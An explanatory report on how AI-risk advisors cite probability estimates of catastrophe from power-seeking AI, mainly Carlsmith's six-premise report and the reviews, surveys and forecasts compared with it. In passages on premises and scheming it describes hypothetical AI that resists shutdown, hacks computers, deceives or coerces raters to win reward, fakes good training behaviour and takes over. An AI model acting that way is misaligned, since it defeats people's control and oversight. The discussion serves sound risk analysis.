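# How career and donation advisors used estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI

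## What the advisors publish and what to check when they cite a risk estimate

Career and donation advisors are non-profit organisations that compare the world's problems and tell people which ones most deserve their careers or donations. Several rank the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the top. To show how large those dangers are, they have cited reports, surveys and forecasts that estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They have relied most on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides the danger into six steps and gives a probability for each. Carlsmith included many warnings about his numbers, which people can easily leave out when they repeat the numbers.

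### The three main advisors

80,000 Hours (2026) gives free career advice to English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45. Its best-known publications are its problem profiles, articles that make a case for how pressing a world problem is and explain how to work on it. It also publishes career reviews, a podcast, videos and a job board, advises people one to one, and finds candidates for employers. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, and conceded in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that not everyone shares its views. Factory farming, global health and climate change remain on its list of problems, but it no longer actively investigates issues unrelated to advanced AI. According to its page *Our donors*, it had received about £45 million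 by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The next largest listed donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million.

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving. It started in 2015, charges no membership fee, and had over 2,050 members from more than 45 countries by April 2025. Its staff write research reports on subjects like biosecurity and advanced AI, recommend charities, and run funds that pool donations. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund makes grants on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and relations between great powers. In 2025, by its own count, Founders Pledge advised 254 members and their families and helped members move $193 million to its recommendations. Founders Pledge's *Unlocking extraordinary impact* puts its unaudited operating costs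 for that year at $11.6 million. Members paid over 30% of the costs in 2024, and companies and foundations, including Coefficient Giving, also contribute. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* records an earlier grant of $1.5 million.

Giving What We Can serves a wider public. It asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life, and its *We're a global community giving part of our income* counts 11,152 people who have done so. It publishes cause pages, which introduce a problem and the case for funding it, and it recommends funds and charities through its own donation platform. Its researchers assess charity evaluators rather than individual charities, and it bases its recommendations on those assessments. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports about $80 million a year in recorded donations. In 2025, 14%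 of pledge donations went to reducing global catastrophic risks, its category that includes AI. Individuals and foundations pay its costs, and Giving What We Can's *Transparency* lists Open Philanthropy as its largest funder so far.

The same page lists several conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy also funds many of the evaluators on which Giving What We Can relies. William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can, also founded 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can's chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers, used to work at Founders Pledge. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, similarly describe the wider field as a community with a distinctive shared culture and close ties to major donors. Because of these ties, a reader who finds the same figure on three of these sites has probably not found three independent judgements, though that doesn't make the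 figure wrong.

### How an advisor differs from a grantmaker

An advisor leaves the decision to the reader, while a grantmaker chooses who receives the money. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Some organizations are both funders and advisors. Coefficient Giving describes itself as both, and now works with many donors. Founders Pledge, an advisor, also makes grants. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes "active grantmaking", in which staff find a team, help design the project and provide the first money. Giving What We Can's research team allocates the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund. When an advisor also runs a fund, its account of a risk is also part of the case for donating to that fund.

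Carlsmith wrote his report as an employee of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he had worked since 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith*. His acknowledgements end with "The views expressed here are my own," so a page that credits his number to "Open Philanthropy" presents one employee's opinion as the institution's finding. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report and make their own predictions on the same questions.

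### What readers decide on the strength of these pages

By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 "plan changes", meaning major career decisions that people said they might not have made without it. It guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000. On its AI careers page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, it now claims to have helped over 1,000 people move their careers towards reducing AI risk. These are the organisation's own counts, and they don't distinguish people persuaded by a probability from people who liked the podcast or got a useful introduction. Still, a career change takes years, and the probability is one of the few parts of the argument that a newcomer can remember in a single line.

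Checking that line takes effort because Carlsmith states his overall figure in the abstract, but the section where he explains each number, and why readers should hold it "very lightly", begins on page 47.

### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power. Carlsmith takes his definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, another co-founder of Giving What We Can, who wrote of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both donation advisors classify AI as a global catastrophic risk, a category with a lower threshold. Founders Pledge uses the term for threats that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and humanity could recover from many disasters of that size.

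Power-seeking AI means an AI system that gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because power helps it reach its goals. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to cut one off during certain storms. This is harmful, but it is not power-seeking. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. The worry is that more resources and fewer interruptions would help an AI achieve almost any objective. The definition excludes a dictator using obedient AI to seize a country, which 80,000 Hours treats as a separate problem.

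A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 5% in an event would regard odds of 19 to 1 against it as fair. Estimates of the risk of AI takeover are credences because there are no past takeovers to count, as an insurer counts past house fires. Carlsmith calls his numbers "rough subjective credences". Although such estimates are not measurements, they can be well or badly reasoned, and people can compare them and argue over them.

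### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Advisors rank problems by scale (how bad the problem is), neglectedness (how little people are already doing about it) and tractability (how far extra work would help). 80,000 Hours once defined tractability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The share might be 10% or more for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for one where it is slow.

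An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose a disaster would kill 10 million people and has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected toll, deaths multiplied by probability, is 1 million. If 10,000 people work on prevention and doubling their number would remove 1% of the problem, that would save 10,000 lives in expectation, or one for each new worker. If only 100 people worked in the field, the same 1% would come to 100 lives for each new worker. The risk estimate affects only scale, so lowering the probability from 10% to 5% would halve all of these results.

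In practice the advisors rarely do the multiplication. Arden Koehler, then website director of 80,000 Hours, explained its ranking method in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Staff and outside advisers give their views, and one person combines them by judgement rather than a formula. Earlier versions of the site carried numerical scores, but Koehler wrote that the team dropped them because the calculations gave "a misleading sense of precision" and were not driving its views. Giving What We Can also explains its reasoning in words rather than numbers. In *Reducing global catastrophic risks* it calls the area the least tractable of its high-priority causes, but recommends it because the threats are so large and so few projects address them.

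### Five parts of a risk estimate

A complete estimate has five parts: the event, the period, the conditions assumed, whose belief it is, and the spread around it. A reader can check a citation by comparing each part with the original. A part is kept if its meaning is unchanged, hardened if the citation makes it firmer, broader or more authoritative, softened if the citation makes it lower or weaker, and dropped if the citation omits it.

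Suppose an engineer wrote this about a dam in 2020, "My rough guess is a 6% chance that it floods the town by 2050 if nobody raises the wall, though on other days I would say anything from 2% to 15%." Later writers might treat each part of that sentence as follows.

| Part | Kept | Hardened | Softened | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "flood the town" | "destroy the town" | "flood a few cellars" | "a 6% risk from the dam" |
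| Period | "by 2050" | "by 2030" | "by 2120" | no date |
| Conditions | "if nobody raises the wall" | "even with a higher wall" | "if nobody raises the wall and a record storm comes" | no condition |
| Whose belief | "one engineer's rough guess" | "engineers have calculated" | "some residents worry" | "there is a 6% chance" |
| Spread | "6%, or anything from 2% to 15%" | "6%, give or take half a point" | "perhaps as little as 2%" | "6%" |

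People who cite AI risk estimates most often misstate the event by calling it "extinction". Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so its chance can be no higher than the chance of existential catastrophe and may be a good deal lower. Anyone who repeats Carlsmith's figure as the chance that AI kills everyone is making a stronger claim than he did. Calling it "the risk from AI" also goes beyond his estimate, which covers only power-seeking systems, though a total that included other dangers from AI would be at least as high.

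The period a risk estimate covers matters more than readers tend to expect. If the engineer's 6% over 30 years reflects a steady yearly risk, that risk is about 0.2% a year, or roughly 19% over a century. A writer who changes "6% by 2050" to "6% over the next hundred years" would therefore understate the risk by about two thirds.

A citation can also misstate an estimate by leaving out its condition. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the council raises the wall, and is sure that a higher wall would hold. Her overall probability of a flood is then 3%, but a citation that leaves out "if the wall isn't raised" would give it as 6%. Carlsmith likewise gives the probability of each of his six steps on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, so only the product of all six can be cited without a condition.

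Readers can check when an estimate was made as well as whose it is. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022, so a page that later presented 5% as his current view would have understated it.

Spread can mean how much one person's number changes from day to day, as with the engineer, or how much several people disagree. A survey average hides that disagreement and may not match any respondent's view. The spread is also the part most likely to be left out of a headline figure, the single probability that an advisor puts in a summary, such as the roughly 10% that 80,000 Hours used for a time. A single number doesn't show a range, so the writer needs to add one.

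When a citation leaves out part of an estimate, readers fill the gap themselves. Many will take a missing condition to mean "whatever happens" and a missing author to mean "experts", so an omission can make a figure seem stronger, just as a false statement can. A citation can also strengthen some parts of an estimate while weakening others. "Engineers give the dam a 6% chance of destroying the town by 2120" strengthens the event and the source, weakens the period, and leaves out the condition and the spread, even though 6% is the number the engineer wrote.

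## Reading the original estimate: Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Carlsmith released his report as a draft in April 2021 and published the version most people now cite in June 2022. He assigned probabilities to the steps of his argument so that people who disagreed with him could show exactly which steps they disputed. Earlier works such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued that advanced AI might escape human control, but Bostrom did not assign probabilities to the steps of his argument.

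Carlsmith is concerned that a power-seeking AI might resist the people trying to repair the damage it causes. A crashed plane or a leaking reactor does terrible damage too, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. If such AI systems were also more capable than the people trying to stop them, humanity might lose control for good.

### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each credence after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

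The argument begins with the claim that it will become possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These systems would beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gives this claim a 65% probability but doesn't defend the number in the report. He bases it on his reading of research at Open Philanthropy and of expert opinion, and encourages readers with other forecasts to use those instead.

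Carlsmith next gives an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems. Running a company or acting as a personal assistant seems to require planning and a good grasp of the world. Developers who didn't want those traits might still get them as a by-product of training. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do the same work.

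The next premise concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that APS systems which never seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually encounter, will be much harder to build than systems which would do so but still look attractive to use. This premise could be true even if safe systems are possible. It could also be false when safe systems are hard to build, if the unsafe ones are obviously unsafe and nobody wants them.

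Carlsmith explained the difficulty of training AI systems to do what developers want in a talk to a Harvard audience in March 2022, which he later posted as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. Developers often train a system on a stand-in for what they want, such as a person's mark out of ten. A powerful system might get a ten by deceiving the person who gives the marks or, in an extreme case, by seizing their arm and pressing the button. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose, much as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but people use condoms. But Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release, and regulation, liability and bad publicity to discourage companies from using systems they don't trust.

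The argument also relies on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's version, an AI that misbehaves because its objectives are wrong will very probably seek power too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of this idea supports a version strong enough for the argument to work. If he is right, the 40% is much too high, and so are the estimates calculated from it.

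Carlsmith's fourth premise assumes that people have built misaligned APS systems and deployed some of them. He estimates a 65% chance that these systems will seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. His estimate isn't higher partly because he expects smaller incidents to come first and alert people to the problem.

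Carlsmith gives 40% to the claim that the damage grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power, and says he can imagine increasingly severe failures that people still contain. He gives 95% to the claim that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, but admits that he hasn't thought about this one very much.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
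|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

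Readers can use the right-hand column to check citations. Someone who writes that Carlsmith sees a 40% chance of AI disempowering humanity has taken a number from the middle column and left out its conditions. His unconditional estimate is 5.4%. The table also gives a rarely quoted figure, a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI by 2070, whether or not humanity recovers from it.

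### The caveats

Carlsmith's two published totals break down into the five parts of a risk estimate as follows.

| Part | April 2021: about 5% | May 2022: above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Existential catastrophe by way of all six premises | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI |
| Period | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Conditions | None, once all six credences are multiplied | None |
| Whose belief | Carlsmith's own, not Open Philanthropy's | The same |
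| Spread | About 0.1% to 40% with low and high inputs; about 1% to 10% from day to day | None given |

Carlsmith calls the 5% a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" in his introduction. The wide range in the table comes from testing the premises with pessimistic and then optimistic numbers. When he discussed the draft online in 2021, he gave the result as 0.1% to 40%. The narrower range describes how much his central estimate varies, which he says it does "depending on my mood" and on which considerations he has in mind. An advisor who wanted to convey the spread could use either range, but they measure different things.

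Carlsmith also warns that he hasn't worded the premises precisely enough for forecasters to bet on them. Two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He finds the overall probability of humanity losing power less ambiguous than the individual premises.

Several of Carlsmith's caveats suggest that his 5% estimate is too low. The estimate covers only power-seeking AI, and even for that danger it is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he thinks differences of that size are "in the noise anyway". A later end date would also raise the estimate.

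Carlsmith also gives reasons his estimate may be too high. He describes the whole story as "a very specific way things could go", and suspects that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI are his friends and colleagues, and that most of them are in his circle because they worry about it. He tried to account for both doubts in his numbers, but admits that this is hard.

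Carlsmith also says he isn't addressing what anyone could do to lower the risk, or how such work compares with work on other problems. Career and donation advisors therefore have to assess tractability and neglectedness using other sources.

### The rise to above 10%, and how the estimate ages

Carlsmith added the May 2022 figure of "above 10%" in short notes to the abstract, the introduction and the chapter on probabilities, but he did not publish new credences for the premises alongside it. The text keeps the six original credences, which multiply to about 5%, so anyone who lists them and gives the total as 10% is combining estimates from two different times. Reporting the new figure as "10%" also slightly understates it.

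Shorter timelines can't account for all of Carlsmith's revision. If APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070 and the other five credences stayed the same, the product would be 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 7.9%. This figure is an illustration, and Carlsmith has not endorsed it. To get above 10%, he must have raised at least one of the other credences or given more weight to dangers that fall outside the premises.

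As of late 2026, Carlsmith's 65% estimate that such systems would arrive by 2070 looks low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW (November 2026) reported in *"I was seriously wrong"*. Both groups are forecasting more capable AI than Carlsmith's premise requires. His premise needs AI to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, and it allows over forty more years for that to happen.

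The other credences might change too, so a proper update would need new estimates for all six premises. When Carlsmith gave 40% to the alignment premise, he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive before 2030, developers will have had less than a fifth of that time. An early arrival would also leave four decades before 2070 in which a disaster could happen, though people could use that time to learn from smaller failures.

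Carlsmith has since published another probability that readers could easily mistake for an update of this one. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a probability of about 25% that an AI will perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. The estimate assumes that developers use baseline machine learning methods to train AIs that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. It has no end date, and it is not the probability of catastrophe, because a schemer might fail or be caught. It bears most closely on the alignment premise, because scheming is one way a dangerous system could look attractive to use. In 2021 Carlsmith had written that he didn't know how common such deception would be.

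### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to read the draft and give their own credences. Carlsmith published the results in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He began with ten reviews and added one in 2022 and another in 2023. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to above 77%. Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's original 5%. The median was a little under 3%, but three high estimates raised the average to about 17%. Neither figure is a poll of experts, because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, who included philosophers, AI researchers and people already known for strong views on the subject. It asked them only for "a loose sense" of what they thought of claims that the organisers called imprecise, according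 to the instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

David Thorstad, the philosopher whose 2026 paper argues against instrumental convergence, gave the lowest estimate. He thought APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, at 75%, but he put 0.1% on the alignment premise and 0.5% on humanity losing power. Those two answers alone reduce the total by a factor of 200,000. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure much too low. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity could fail even if alignment was not very hard.

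The exchange between Carlsmith and Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of the most useful in the set because it reaches a specific point of disagreement. Aschenbrenner estimated the risk at 0.5%. He argued that rivals and institutions already keep badly aligned agents, such as China and Amazon, in check, and he expected competing AI systems to do the same to a rogue one. If that failed, governments could cut off its supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres. He thought catastrophe was plausible mainly if a single system improved itself very suddenly, or if many systems deceived people in the same way for years.

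Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep one another in check while humans lost out to all of them. Similarly, humans compete constantly and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. He also saw good reason for many systems to fail at once, since everyone who builds an APS system will build a misaligned one if nobody has worked out how to align them. The two men therefore disagree less about whether AI systems would compete than about whether people, with whatever tools they can still trust, would remain strong enough to affect the outcome.

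Some of the 2021 answers have become outdated faster than Carlsmith's. The philosopher David Wallace reached a total of about 2%, largely because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. If that chance were 100% and his other answers stayed the same, his total would be about 17%. The same change would raise Aschenbrenner's total only from 0.5% to about 2%, because he mostly doubted the later steps.

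### What the superforecasters thought

Good Judgment's superforecasters (21 of them, according to Carlsmith's collection of reviews) later read the report and answered almost the same questions as the earlier reviewers, at first without seeing one another's answers. Some had expertise in AI. The group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by way of all six premises was 0.3%.

Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters and other superforecasters who joined them could challenge each other and revise their numbers. After the final updates in May 2023, the median was 1%, more than three times the earlier figure. The group had also changed, so persuasion may not explain all of the rise. A citation should specify which median it uses.

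The table compares the May 2023 medians with the credences of Carlsmith and three reviewers. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought in 2021 that APS systems were as likely as not by 2030.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 77% | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
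| Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 40% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 65% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the first three rows gives 42% for them and 21% for him, so they thought it twice as likely that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting and safe ones are much harder to build. Carlsmith gave a 26% chance that such a world would go on to a trillion-dollar disaster and then to the loss of human power, but the superforecasters' medians for those two steps multiply to just over 1%. A writer who reports only "superforecasters say 1%" leaves the impression that they doubted the technology, when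 they doubted that people would fail to contain it.

Their probability for the final premise was also far lower, at 40% compared with his 95%. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, since it depends on how bad a future without human control would be. He didn't think their forecasting skill gave him much reason to defer to them on it. The difference has a limited effect, because using his figure would multiply the product of their probabilities by less than two and a half.

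Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that the exercise had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but hadn't changed it much. The written arguments didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-range questions carries over to questions about 2070. Both reasons are fair, but they would let him discount almost any low estimate from the superforecasters. He had anticipated that problem, reasoning that if high estimates from them would have made him more confident, low ones had to make him at least a little less so.

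The same forecasters also answered a separate question about out-of-control AGI. They estimated that if AGI arrives by 2070, it has a 6% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the overall risk from AGI arriving by that date is 2.4%. The group's figures of 0.3%, 1%, 2.4% and 6% don't contradict each other, because they differ in the event, the period, the condition or the stage of the exercise.

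### Whether six steps push the answer too low

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that dividing a claim into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple stage fallacy. One cause is that people dislike giving very high probabilities. If someone should assign 95% to each of six steps but cautiously assigns 80%, the product falls from about 74% to 26%, even though each answer looks reasonable on its own.

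The steps may also be more closely linked than people realise. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about some technology, and that a disaster happens only if two safeguards both fail. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Overall, each has a 50% chance of failing, so someone who multiplies 50% by 50% gets a 25% chance of disaster. But one safeguard's failure is strong evidence that the world is careless, which raises the other's chance of failing to 82%. The correct chance of disaster is therefore 50% times 82%, or 41%. To use Carlsmith's method properly, a forecaster has to assume at each step that all the earlier steps have happened, and revise the probability of the next one accordingly.

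Rob Bensinger, who also accused effective altruists of understating AI risk in public, raised the objection soon after Carlsmith posted the draft. Soares went further. He argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so survival, rather than catastrophe, should be broken down into a long list of conditions. In his own estimate, he gave 85% to APS systems arriving, 95% to alignment being hard in roughly Carlsmith's sense, and 95% to catastrophe after that, which multiply to about 77%.

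Carlsmith anticipated the objection. In an appendix, he rewrites the argument with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity to the point of existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He also restates the premises to describe things going well, and gets matching results. He concedes that this is a weak test, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps and made his numbers consistent. But he points out that some events really do require many separate things to happen, and that a short argument can mislead by hiding this.

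Other people's estimates give the critics some support. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when they considered the whole question at once. Both gaps are in the direction the objection predicts, though part of the superforecasters' gap may come from the arithmetic, since the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. Most of the other reviewers gave totals that match their products, which could mean that they saw no problem or that they just multiplied their credences.

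This justifies treating the product as one piece of evidence about Carlsmith's view, alongside his remark that he would go a percentage point or two higher, but it doesn't give a reliable correction factor.

### Why an average can sit above most of the estimates

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, used Carlsmith's six steps to argue that people had been overestimating the risk. He wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe from AGI at around 15% and had said it would change its plans substantially if that estimate dropped below 3%.

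Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them about steps like Carlsmith's, but assumed AGI and set no end date. Multiplying the average answers together gave 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random person's answer for each step and multiplied the answers together. He borrowed the technique from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans see no sign of alien civilisations.

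The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. This happens because high and low draws don't cancel out when multiplied. A single answer of 10% cuts the product to a tenth, and no later answer can raise it again, because even the highest possible answer, 100%, leaves the product unchanged. Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean, which for 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product, and got 1.6%. He found the same pattern when he ran the method on the original credences from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with low-risk results much more common than high-risk ones.

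The pattern is real, but the 1.6% is easy to misuse. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, nine with a 1% risk of catastrophe and one with a 60% risk. The geometric mean is about 1.5%, and in nine of the ten worlds the true risk is lower than that. But someone who doesn't know which world they live in faces a 6.9% chance of catastrophe, the ordinary average, with most of the danger coming from the one bad world. That average is the number to use in working out expected deaths or fair betting odds. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. He also says that most work on AI risk that was cost-effective before his analysis would still be cost-effective after it.

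Bates's 1.6% also differs from Carlsmith's 5% because it leaves out the chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070. The two estimates are answers to different questions, so Bates's shouldn't be presented as a correction of Carlsmith's. Bates acknowledges flaws in his survey, including that respondents understood the question about alignment in different ways.

The objection about multiple stages and Bates's argument can both be right, because the first concerns a mistake that one person may make in choosing the numbers, while the second concerns what an average hides once many people have chosen theirs. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show Bates's point without any simulation. They averaged about 17%, and nine of the twelve were lower.

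## Comparing it with the surveys and forecasts cited beside it

Advisors usually cite Carlsmith's estimate alongside Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020), surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and a 2022 forecasting tournament. These estimates are for different events over different periods, so they aren't repeated measurements of one thing, even though several lie between 3% and 10%.

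### Ord's 1 in 10

Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. His total for all existential risks is 1 in 6, and AI makes up more than half of it. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and nuclear war 1 in 1,000.

Aird (2020), who collected dozens of such estimates in a public database, quotes a warning from Ord beside the total. Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, because he means them only "to show the right order of magnitude". If "1 in 10" is accurate only to the nearest factor of ten, it covers roughly 3% to 30%. Both of Carlsmith's totals fall inside that range, so the figures don't show that Ord was twice as worried as Carlsmith was in 2021.

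Writers also misreport what Ord estimated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but his estimate was for existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, and it covered a period ending twenty years later.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered two of those venues and had 738 respondents. Both surveys asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the wording of the cause and the period varied between versions, and each respondent saw one version chosen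 at random.

| Cause and period in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no period | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no period | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) |

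The 5% for the first wording therefore comes from 1,321 people in 2023, and from only 149 in 2022. Because people were assigned at random, each smaller group still represents everyone who took the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* pools the versions to say that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, which is fair because none of the medians is lower.

In both years, the median in the middle row, for disaster through losing control of AI, was twice the median for disaster from AI advances in general. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The wording alone seems to have doubled the answer. The same survey contains a stranger example. Its combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but an even chance that they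 would be able to do every occupation only by 2116.

All respondents also answered a question that assumed human-level AI would exist at some point. The median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. The share who put the chance at 10% or more was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. Anyone who writes that "nearly half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" may be using the 2022 result and leaving out the assumption that human-level AI will exist.

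The survey's 15% response rate could have skewed the result if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts left risk out of the invitation and paid respondents. It also checked the answers of those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found the same median of 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the result to a worried minority, but it also means that many respondents had hardly considered the subject.

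The survey covered Carlsmith's topic only briefly. It listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

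That method identifies people who know what the crowd thinks, and the crowd may be wrong. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who best predicted others' views also gave the lowest risk estimates. But she notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

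The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. Because the first figure is about eight times the second, a citation needs to specify the group. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as near 3% and leaves out the superforecasters' figure.

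The definition had a large effect on the arguments. Several teams argued that killing almost everyone would be very hard. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that an AI would be no more likely to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Those are good reasons to doubt that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, but they have little bearing on whether people would stay in charge. Carlsmith would count it as an existential catastrophe if humans came to live as raccoons do now. A forecaster could therefore consistently accept his 5% and answer 0.38% here.

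The 0.38% is also easy to confuse with the 0.3% from the superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report. They took part in a separate exercise, and their figure is for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

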